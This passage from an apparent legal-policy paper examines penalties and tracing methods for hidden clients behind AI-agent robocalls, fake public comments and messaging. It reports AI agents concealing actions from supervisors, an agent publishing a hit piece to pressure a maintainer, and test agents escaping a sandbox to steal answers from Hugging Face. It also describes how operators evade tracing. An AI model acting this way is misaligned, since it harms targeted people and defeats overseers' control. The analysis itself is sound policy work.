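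Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that, under the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *FCC v. AT&T*, nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the Justice Department sues and wins in a federal court, which considers the case afresh. The carrier's $1 million is therefore the only large payment that the authorities clearly secured.

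### What a beneficiary penalty would have done to the Phillips campaign

Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was running against Biden in that primary. His campaign paid Kramer's company more than $250,000 in December 2023 and January 2024 for help getting on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, according to CNN's *Former consultant for Dean Phillips’ campaign admits to role* (2024). Both the campaign and Kramer said the campaign knew nothing about the robocall. KGW reported that NBC News, which had interviewed the magician, had no evidence that the campaign directed him.

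Phillips stood to gain if Biden's supporters stayed home, but nobody has shown that he gained any votes, and Biden won as a write-in. If the law required an actual gain, the government could not have proved one. If it required only a likely gain, the campaign might have owed $6 million for calls that, on the available evidence, it neither ordered nor knew about. Every other candidate on the ballot also stood to gain from the calls.

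Kramer testified that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI and get it regulated. The FCC ruled on AI-generated voices on February 8, eighteen days after the calls. If Kramer was telling the truth, the beneficiaries were instead people who favored that ruling, and no sensible law would fine them.

The Phillips campaign's contract with Kramer makes it only a slightly better target for a penalty than its rivals. Getting on the ballot in Pennsylvania is a different job from phoning voters in New Hampshire, so agency law would treat the calls as Kramer's own project. A rule based on what the campaign should have known would require some warning sign. CNN reports that Kramer had a history of producing robocalls, but that is a weak warning sign because robocalls are often legal and campaigns hire people who make them.

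The penalty would also have come too late to matter much. The FCC issued its order eight months after the primary, when a losing campaign usually has no staff, little money and no further election to contest. The threat of a penalty could still have made a campaign more careful about its contractors beforehand, which might prevent some misconduct by people it supervises, but it would do little to stop a consultant who acts without telling the campaign.

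### Millions of comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required broadband providers to treat internet traffic equally. Federal agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations, and the FCC received more than 22 million on this proposal. In 2021 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

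Both sides of the net neutrality debate used fake public comments. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reports that one college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million, and that the broadband industry's campaign accounted for another 8.5 million, all opposed to the rules.

According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, an industry-funded nonprofit called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on that campaign. Most of the money came from three of the country's largest broadband companies. The industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. As a commissioner in 2013, Pai had favored holding sellers responsible for telemarketers they did not control.

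The nonprofit's lobbying firm arranged for lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to recruit supporters. They were supposed to offer rewards such as gift cards and sweepstakes entries to people who joined the campaign. Nearly all of the lead generators instead made up the responses, using real people's names and personal information. One comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

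New York settled with six of these companies, and the San Diego district attorney and Colorado shared in two of the settlements. The table uses figures from Law & Crime and Insurance Journal (2023).

| Company | Fake comments in the FCC proceeding | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 | Up to $2.20 |
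| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 | 46 cents |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient, which passed on other companies' responses | More than 840,000 | $85,000 | Up to 10 cents |

The last column probably overstates the penalties, because several of these companies had also faked messages in other campaigns. Even so, the contractors together paid about $5 million in penalties, more than the whole campaign had cost, while the industry paid none.

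James's office did not find that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had broken New York law, because it found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge" of the fraud. But it found that the organizers had "ignored several significant red flags," according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Those red flags would have been central to the case under a rule like section 7705 of the CAN-SPAM Act, which covers businesses that should have known.

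A rule based on benefit alone would have reached the three big funders, but also every small broadband company that welcomed the repeal and had paid nothing toward the campaign. It would also have made the many websites and streaming services that wanted to keep net neutrality answer for the actions of a student they had probably never heard of. Asking who paid for a campaign works much better than asking who gained from it, because the $4.2 million left records, while the political gain was spread over an entire industry.

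### Southern California's gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject rules meant to shift new furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

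*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Government Technology, treats the comments as the work of AI. CiviClick's chief executive later told reporters that the company had not used AI in this campaign, although it offers such tools, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Neither this denial nor any published evidence settles whether AI was used.

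It is also unclear how many comments were fake. The district wrote to 172 of the people named on them, and five replied. Two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. If those five were a random sample of the 20,000, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably were not, because people who never wrote to the district may be more or less likely to answer a strange email about it.

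The emails' effect on the vote is uncertain because the rules also faced other opposition. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly mattered, since most agenda items attract fewer than ten. But the campaign's organizer, the consultant Matt Klink, pointed out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

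Klink did not answer questions about who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a public opponent of the rules, but the firm has more than 100 clients. Looking at who gained would not identify the payer, because gas companies, appliance makers, landlords and any homeowner who wanted a cheap gas heater all gained.

A little more is known about the money in a similar dispute around San Francisco. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that sent at least 85 emails against another water-heater rule. At least ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the emails sent in their names. Lobbying disclosures show that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). Neither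 Chevron nor the council would say what the money was for. In March, lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). By August, Ohio officials were dealing with seemingly fake comments on clean energy, as SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports.

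### Taking the office away

British election law takes away a political gain, so it does not need to put a monetary value on it. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, a voter or a losing candidate can ask a special election court to void a result. The court must do so if it finds the winner guilty, personally or "by his agents," of a corrupt or illegal practice. Corrupt practices include bribery, impersonating voters, and "treating," which means buying votes with food, drink or entertainment. Illegal practices, such as paying canvassers, are generally less serious.

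The candidate does not have to have known about the wrongdoing. Judges also read "agent" much more broadly here than in ordinary agency law. A volunteer can be an agent without a contract, and even while disobeying instructions, if the candidate knows they are canvassing. The Act's three main routes to annulment differ in how closely the candidate must be connected to the wrongdoer.

| Ground | Whose act counts | Must it have affected the result? |
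|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or illegal practice (section 159) | The candidate's or an agent's | No |
| False statement of fact about a rival's character, made by an ordinary agent (section 106) | The agent's | Yes, unless the candidate or the official election agent approved it or paid to circulate it |
| General corruption (section 164) | Anyone's, if done to promote the candidate's election | Offenses must be so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected it |

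The general corruption rule is close to a pure beneficiary rule, since the winner can lose office over the acts of strangers. The offenses must be widespread, so one foolish supporter cannot undo an election.

Under the Act, candidates whose agents committed treating, undue influence (improper pressure on voters) or an illegal practice keep the seat if they prove that the agent acted against orders, that they and their election agent took all reasonable steps to prevent offenses, that the offenses were trivial and limited, and that their campaign was otherwise clean. This exception does not cover bribery or impersonating voters. A court can also excuse an illegal practice that resulted from an honest mistake, such as a miscalculation.

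Candidates must prove all of this, so good precautions are not enough if the offense was large. Suppose a volunteer's AI agents send a million voters a message that amounts to undue influence. A candidate who had forbidden such messages and monitored the volunteers would still lose the seat, because an offense on that scale is not trivial. This rule is harsher than the reasonable-procedures defense in Britain's fraud law.

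The best-known recent case is *Erlam v Rahman* (2015). Lutfur Rahman had won the 2014 election for mayor of Tower Hamlets, a borough of East London, and four voters challenged the result. The judge, Richard Mawrey, found Rahman guilty of postal-vote fraud and voter impersonation committed by his agents. He also found Rahman personally guilty of bribery through council grants and of making false statements about his main opponent, John Biggs. Mawrey also found general corruption. He voided the election, and Rahman could not stand again for five years. Biggs won the new election.

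Because Mawrey found Rahman personally guilty, the case provides little evidence of how a court would treat an innocent candidate. It is better evidence that annulment can work without anyone estimating what the office was worth or exactly how many votes the offenses produced. But the case was expensive, and four private citizens had to take the financial risk of bringing it. Annulment also does not keep a politician out of office for good, since Rahman won the mayoralty again in 2022.

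Annulment would have done nothing in New Hampshire, because Phillips lost. It also works poorly when a campaign aims to prevent something. If a court voided the Southern California vote, the region would still have no heater rules until the board voted again, and the opponents would have the delay they wanted. Voiding the net neutrality repeal would have restored the old rules, but the same commissioners could have repealed them again without relying on the fake comments.

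### Discarding, disclosing and excluding

Discarding fake public comments is the nearest equivalent to Google ignoring spam links. It hurts no innocent beneficiary, and an agency can do it without knowing who the client is. But the agency has to do it before making its decision, and James published her findings more than three years after the FCC's vote.

It also requires telling fake comments from genuine ones. Schneier on Security (2021) observed that investigators caught the net neutrality fakes because they were fairly crude, and that AI can write comments that seem real. Asking people directly, as the Southern California district tried to do, is also difficult. Had the district discarded every comment whose supposed author did not reply, it would have rejected 167 of the 172, including those from people who had written but missed the email. Its staff have instead considered a secure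 portal that would check people before they comment, but this would also deter some people with real opinions.

Agencies can reduce the gain more simply by giving less weight to the number of comments. An argument about the cost of rewiring old houses is equally good whether one person or 20,000 people make it, so a campaign has little reason to manufacture copies if the regulator answers each argument once. Elected board members will find this harder because they reasonably want to know how many of their constituents are angry.

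Disclosure suits paid campaigns particularly well because the client is partly paying for the appearance that nobody paid. If Klink's emails had named their funder, board members could have decided whether to discount them. But the disclosure would have to come with the comments. Reporting on Chevron's payment appeared months after Bay Area staff had recommended a year's delay. A funder could also still pay through a business group with many members, as the Bay Area disclosures show.

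Exclusion, or barring someone from taking part again, works best against the people who run such campaigns. The order against Kramer is one example, and New York's first settlements required the lead generators to reform how they run future campaigns. Exclusion is a bad sanction for the funder. A gas company has relevant information about gas heaters, and a regulator that refused to hear from it would know less about the likely costs. An AI operator excluded by one agency can return under a new name, so the bar has to cover the individuals behind the company.

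### Political speech and sabotage

Penalties here raise a free-speech objection that hardly arises with supplements. Candidates and causes depend on supporters they don't control, and a candidate who might be penalized for anything a supporter does has a reason to discourage support. American constitutional law disfavors that result. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to hold participants in a civil rights boycott liable for other people's violence merely because they belonged to the same group. A politician who only benefited from a stranger's message has an even weaker connection to it.

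The objection does not apply to impersonation. The lead generators' comments were wrong because the people named had never agreed to them, and a rule against submitting comments without consent leaves everyone free to speak. But a law against "AI-generated" or "paid" comments would penalize legitimate speech. A tenant who asks a chatbot to write to the air district, reads the letter and sends it has expressed an opinion, even if an advocacy group paid for the chatbot. A better rule is James's recommendation that advocacy groups get valid consent before submitting a comment in someone's name.

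Disclosure rules can harm people with unpopular views, who may need anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in a case about a woman who had handed out her own. The Court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules for large spenders, including in *Citizens United* (2010). A rule that applied only to those paying for, say, 1,000 or more comments would not affect individuals who comment for themselves, but would still have covered Broadband for America.

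Sabotage is a greater danger in elections than in commerce. A company that frames a competitor usually shares the benefit with the rest of the market, but in a two-candidate race, a candidate who frames the opponent gets all of it. Suppose a candidate who is certain to lose secretly has AI agents send unlawful messages in support of the opponent. If there were a one-in-20 chance that a court would void the result and an even chance of winning the new election, the candidate would have a 2.5 percent chance of taking office. The messages might cost only a few thousand dollars.

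The British statute partly guards against this. General corruption requires offenses committed "for the purpose of promoting" the winner's election, and a saboteur's purpose is the opposite. The winner is therefore protected if the court discovers who sent the messages. Petitioners also have to prove corrupt practices to the criminal standard. The Act gives less protection to a candidate whose reckless but sincere admirer sent the messages, because the admirer's purpose was to help. One person with AI agents could now commit offenses on a scale that once took a large organization, so "widespread" no longer implies that many people were involved. A court could reasonably ask for stronger evidence that the messages changed votes before it voids the election.

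## Finding the client behind an agent

An election court can void a result without learning who sent the unlawful messages, but no court can fine a hidden client until someone identifies them. Investigators usually start with only the message. They may then have to show that a particular person gained from it, paid the operator or asked for it, and proof of one is often weak evidence of the others.

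| Route | Whom it usually leads to | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| What the message promotes | The advertised business | A likely gain |
| Payment records | Whoever paid the operator | Payment |
| Account and model-access logs | The operator | The operator's instructions to its agents |
| Identifiers attached to agents | The operator or registered owner | Which agent acted, and who must answer for it |
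| Court orders to operators | The client | Payment and instruction |

### From the message to the money

The supplement messages link to the seller's website, so an investigator could identify the seller in minutes. The link shows that the seller probably benefits from the messages, but not who paid for them. A link with an affiliate code, which identifies the marketer to credit for a sale, is better evidence. If the seller's accounts show that it pays commission on that code, the investigator has also found a business relationship between the seller and the marketer. Fake complaints about a restaurant, however, contain no link to follow.

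A $5,000 transfer from the seller to the operator proves that they did business, but not what the seller bought. For example, the Phillips campaign paid Kramer's company more than $250,000, and on the available evidence none of it was for the robocalls. Payment records are more convincing when the amount and date fit the messaging campaign. If the operator charges half a cent a message, a $5,000 payment the day before it sends a million messages is hard to explain as payment for anything else.

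American banks must check who their customers are, so investigators can normally trace an account to a real person or company. But they have to know whose records to request, and a client can pay in cryptocurrency or through an intermediary.

When an AI agent buys something, the payment does much to identify the client behind it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that online sellers already require a card or account, so a financial institution stands behind the buyer. This protection disappears when an agent can act without paying or logging in. The paper's example is software that books restaurant tables to resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no one to charge. People who receive unwanted messages are in the same position, since an agent doesn't have to pay them.

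### What the model's logs can show

Most operators run their agents on a model hosted by another company, which logs each request under a customer account. The logs may contain everything the operator told the agents. But someone who receives a message from an agent doesn't know which company hosts its model, and that company doesn't see what the agent does outside its systems.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to the account behind it. If the supplement agents answer replies, an investigator can reply to one of their messages and mention an invented reference code. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code ends up in the hosting company's logs. The investigator then sends the code and the time of the reply to the major hosting companies, which search only the sessions active around that time, and a match identifies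 the account.

An operator who expected this could have software reword every reply before the model reads it, which would destroy the code. For such operators, the researchers replace the code with traits of content or style, such as an angry tone combined with a particular topic. A secret combination of several traits is distinctive even though each trait is common. In their tests on conversations, the researchers drew the traits from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations of five. If three of the five are enough for a match, an operator who knows the list but not which five were drawn has to remove 28 of the 30 traits to be certain of avoiding a match. The researchers choose traits that the agent needs in order to respond sensibly, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job.

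Reported detection is near-perfect when the operator isn't trying to hide, and reliable when the operator is. A language model wrote the test conversations, so results in a real fraud investigation could be worse.

The method fails against an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because no outside company has the logs. It is also hard to use on agents that ignore replies. An investigator would have to guess what the agents will read next and plant something there, such as a decoy address on a website where they collect contacts. Even a successful search leads only to the operator's account, which may be in a false name. The logs identify the seller if the operator pasted the seller's instructions into the prompts, but they add little to what the message already showed if the operator only told the agents to promote a website.

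The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows how hard it can be to trace agents to the company behind them. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the link became clear only when the two companies' investigations converged.

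### Identifiers for agents

Agents could instead carry identification from the start. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. For example, an agent's internet phone calls could carry a tag that leads to the person controlling the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep that person's name private and release it when the law requires, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

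Each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI? (2026)* notes that two agents built from the same release share the same model fingerprint, so the fingerprint cannot distinguish one operator's agents from another's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* recommends giving each copy a permanent identifier linked to the people it works for, and logging each handoff between agents. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, including the instructions passed along. If the seller's own agent hired the operator's agent, which then hired several others, those records might be the only way to trace the work back to the seller.

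Existing identifiers do not reliably link an agent to its client. Internet users can share an IP address, and the address can change. A login token works with only one service. Operators can strip identifying data from a file or message.

Few agents on the market identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven publish stable technical details that let a website recognize them. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, and the signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify the user behind it. The maker of another agent, BrowserUse, advertises that the agent can get past systems that block bots. The index relied on documentation, so some agents may disclose more than their makers document.

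Identifiers also create risks. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked identity data could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that criminals could steal an identifier or use it to pick targets. A more basic problem for a beneficiary penalty is that an identifier normally points to whoever runs the agent. It would expose a hidden client only if it also recorded whom the agent was working for and the operator entered that truthfully.

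### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for tying agents to people. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-weight agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home has been using a defense contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which system approved the change.

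"Thin" identity connects each action by an AI system to a person or company that can answer for it. The authors expect even people who mean no harm to resist it, because anyone who uses an agent risks liability and would rather its actions were hard to trace.

"Thick" identity concerns the agents themselves. It requires working out which copies, conversations and subagents pursue the same goals and so should count as one actor. The authors think the law will need this because no one can foresee or supervise everything an agent does, so penalizing people will not prevent every harm. They claim only that AI systems change their behavior in response to penalties, not that the systems have feelings.

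They illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and transfer her property to Betty. A court has to know which situation it faces to choose a useful punishment, and with AI agents it usually won't.

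Their solution to both problems is the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp, disclose who they are, and give a managing AI agent a secret cryptographic key.
2. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100.
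3. Banks and other businesses check each permission against a public registry before dealing with an agent.
4. The law treats anything done with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, even if a subagent misused it.

After something goes wrong, investigators can trace the permission back to the A-corp and then to its owners, which solves the thin problem. The authors expect thick identity to emerge without anyone designing it. Agents need money and computing power to accomplish anything, and under this system the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave wide permissions to an agent with different goals would soon lose the A-corp's resources. The authors therefore predict that the A-corps that survive will be those whose agents share the same goals, so that a fine on the A-corp would change how its agents behave. No one has tested this prediction with real companies, and it depends on agents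 managing resources prudently.

An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. The authors favor this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and partly because fining owners for harm they could not practically have prevented would deter nothing. Courts could still hold an owner liable who ordered the wrongdoing, left the A-corp badly underfunded or mixed its money with their own. The authors would accept wider liability if experience showed that this was too lenient.

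Limited liability could still leave the supplement recipients without an effective remedy. If the operator formed an A-corp with $2,000 in it, the registry would lead the recipients only to that $2,000. The seller would not appear in the registry because it is the A-corp's customer, not its owner. An owner could also pay somebody else to register in their place, as people already do with shell companies. For a beneficiary penalty to work, an A-corp would also have to record who hired it and hold enough money to make hiding its client risky.

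Arbel and colleagues don't think people will adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they deal with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to present credentials for significant transactions and make businesses share liability if they fail to check them. That would work well at a bank but less well for email, where a provider may be unable to tell an agent's message from a person's.

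### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A narrower proposal, the AI AGENT Act, is before Congress. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. It would require large online platforms to admit AI agents that users have authorized, and require the agents' providers to register with the FTC.

The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), also contains rules that would help investigators. The FTC would have to ensure that platforms can verify an agent's request for access on a user's behalf. Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do and could not pass their authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. People who run agents for themselves would have to register too.

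But these rules protect users, and a hidden client may be the user. The draft gives the user the records on request, with an exception for records the user has told the agent to delete. A client who wanted to stay hidden could tell the agent to delete the records.

The bill also covers only agents that enter a large platform through its official interface, so it would not cover agents that email strangers. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, and doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee in July, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

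The draft would let private bodies certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply with the law. Experience with website privacy seals is discouraging. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Ben Edelman showing that sites with one well-known seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from one provider or platform, but allows those that depend on fees from many.

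### Getting operators to name their clients

Most of these routes stop at the operator, who usually knows who hired it. A court can order the operator to hand over its contracts, messages and instructions, which together can prove that the client paid for the work and directed it. Since the *Norwich Pharmacal* decision in 1973, English courts have also been able to order even an innocent business that got mixed up in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. Such an order might apply to a bank or the company that hosts the model.

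Court orders fail if the operator is abroad, has destroyed its records, or took the job through an intermediary and never learned the client's name. In the United States, an individual operator can also refuse to testify if the answer might incriminate them, although a company cannot.

Contract law offers a model for making operators more willing to name their clients. Riedl and Desai explain that a person who makes a deal without revealing that they act for somebody else can be sued as though the deal were their own, which gives them a reason to say whom they act for. A legislature could similarly make an operator pay the whole penalty for unlawful messages unless it names its client and proves the connection. An operator with money would then keep good records of its clients, but one with only $2,000 would have little more to lose by staying silent.

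Leniency faces the same limit. The Justice Department does not criminally charge the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A client and an operator could face a similar race. But if an operator can pay only $2,000, forgiving its $4 million fine saves it only $2,000. The offer has to include something else the operator values, such as staying out of prison or keeping the right to work in marketing.

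Rewards work even on people with no assets. When Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, it asked the FTC to report on a system that would pay informants at least 20 percent of the penalty collected. The FTC advised in 2004 that the useful information would come from insiders, and that bringing them forward might take rewards of $100,000, or as much as $250,000 in major cases. Congress never created the system.

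If the reward were 20 percent of the fine, an employee of the operator could earn $800,000 by exposing a supplement seller who paid a $4 million fine. If one campaign in five had an insider willing to do this, the chance of detecting the seller would rise from 5 percent, when the authorities work on their own, to 24 percent. Clients would also have to be more careful about whom they trust.

Rewards also create bad incentives. An operator could solicit the seller's business, send the messages, report the seller and collect $800,000 on top of its $5,000 fee. Under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the federal government, judges can reduce the reward of anyone who planned the fraud, and anyone convicted over it gets no reward. Operators might also accuse a rich company that never hired them. An operator can forge its own logs fairly easily, so courts should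 look for support in records kept by others, such as banks.

### Presuming that the advertiser ordered it

Some city laws avoid the need for an informant. New York City's Administrative Code presumes that a person whose name or telephone number appears on an illegally posted handbill put it up, or had somebody under their control do so. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch anyone posting it, though the person can offer evidence to the contrary.

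A presumption helps the plaintiff more when it is harder to rebut. Under the default rule in federal civil cases, the defendant only has to produce some evidence against it, and the plaintiff must still persuade the court. The supplement seller's sworn denial might be enough. A stronger presumption would require the defendant to persuade the court that it did not order the messages. That would catch the seller more often, but it would also make it harder for the band whose fan promoted its album to clear itself.

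Neither version works well in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that jurors may not presume an element of a crime in a way that shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

The presumption makes sense for handbills because people rarely pay to print and post advertisements for a stranger's business, and fines for posting are too small to make framing a business worthwhile. Both reasons are weaker when a thousand messages cost $5 and the penalty is $4 per message. A legislature could restore some of the lost accuracy by requiring a second fact, such as a payment from the advertised business to the operator. The seller would then have to explain its $5,000 payment, but the presumption would not apply to the band or a framed competitor, because neither paid the operator. It would not apply to the Phillips campaign either, because the robocalls did not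 promote it. However, investigators would have to find the operator first.

Srinivasan instead suggests presuming that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is primarily responsible. This would be easier to apply when several companies' agents combine to cause harm, since a developer can keep the logs that explain what happened. But it would move the penalty away from the person who benefited.

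### When the agent does the hiding

These methods mostly assume that people do the hiding. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law and AI, has raised the possibility that AI agents will do it for them. If an agent tries to serve its client's interests, including by keeping the client out of legal trouble, then making the client liable gives the agent a reason not to break the law, but also a reason to break it in ways that nobody can trace to the client. An AI agent doesn't face the personal penalties that might stop a human employee from doing this.

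Under the deterrence formula, a 5 percent chance of a $4 million fine would cost the supplement seller an average of $200,000, so an agent that weighed only the seller's finances would not send the messages. If the agent could cut the chance to 1 percent by using throwaway accounts and disguising payments, the average cost would fall to $40,000, less than the $50,000 profit. Raising the fine would make obeying the law more attractive, but it would also make hiding more valuable. In tests, AI models have sometimes concealed what they were doing from the people supervising them.

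O'Keefe's main argument is that there is no need to influence agents by holding their clients liable. Liability can influence an agent only if the agent can judge whether an act is unlawful, and an agent that can judge this could refuse to act unlawfully. Hiding reduces the client's expected fine, but it does not make an unlawful message lawful, so an agent built to obey the law would gain nothing by it.

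O'Keefe and several co-authors developed the idea in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025). According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they want developers to design agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even when they would help the client. The law would impose duties directly on the agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. The authors expect that developers won't have to turn every rule into code, because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. They also expect that agents could ask for help in difficult cases.

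One difficulty is that clients and operators choose which agents to use. Riedl and Desai note that AI companies' training often makes models refuse harmful requests, but that a determined user can run a model without that training or try to trick a trained one. An operator who wants to send unlawful messages will pick a model that sends them. Law-following agents would therefore mainly help clients who don't want to break the law. Penalizing clients would give the others a reason to use these agents too.

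Arbel and colleagues rely less on training because they doubt that developers can reliably control an agent's goals. An A-corp would lose money when it broke the law, whether or not any agent inside it had learned to value obedience. But O'Keefe's objection applies here too, since agents that want to protect the A-corp's money could send unlawful messages without using its credentials. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that agents may lie about who they are, and they want credentials to be mandatory partly for that reason.

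An agent also needs accurate facts to obey the law. Suppose the supplement operator bought a list that falsely showed a million people had consented to the messages. An agent that followed the law scrupulously, and had no reason to doubt the list, would still send every message.

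## Acts that benefit nobody, or that the client never wanted

Even when investigators can find the client behind an agent, a penalty makes little sense if the client gained nothing or never wanted the act. It also achieves little if the client is a foreign state, and an agent that has outlived its owner has no client. In these cases, lawmakers and courts have to choose whom to hold responsible among the operator, the developer, and the platforms that provide the agent with services and can cut it off.

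### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reprinted on The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. The operator told it to fix bugs, answer comments and blog about its work, and usually replied to its questions in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me." The agent's settings file included the line "Don't stand down" but no instruction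 to attack anyone. The operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

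Nobody seems to have gained from the attack itself. An hour or two after the story started to spread, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and may have made money from it. Shambaugh thinks the people behind it were probably opportunists with no connection to the operator. A rule that penalized whoever gained might therefore punish them and miss the operator.

The operator could have prevented the attack most easily, since reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes. The companies whose models the agent used were less able to prevent it, because the operator switched between several models and no company saw everything the agent did. GitHub, the code-hosting site where the agent was active, could have removed the agent's account, but only after the harm. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive.

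Carelessness is a better basis for liability here than gain. Gabison and Xian describe negligent supervision, under which a principal is liable for its own failure to supervise an agent that harms somebody. Kolt suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. An operator who wrote "dont ask me" would have trouble showing that they took care, and in California could not argue in defense that the agent acted autonomously.

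A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would go further by making whoever runs a model liable for everything it does. Victims would not have to prove what the operator knew, which is hard when the operator holds the logs. But this would not help Shambaugh collect from someone who is anonymous and may have no money.

### Breaking into Hugging Face to pass a test

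The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a goal that their operator, OpenAI, had set. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had turned off some safeguards to test how well its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped the test environment and stole the test answers from Hugging Face's database. Nobody had told them to do this, and a score obtained with stolen answers was of little use to OpenAI.

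OpenAI deactivated the most capable model involved, tightened its controls and brought in outside reviewers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*), but said Hugging Face would not take legal action for now (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). By late September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Mills (2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*) reported in October that California's attorney general had opened an inquiry but that nobody had brought criminal charges.

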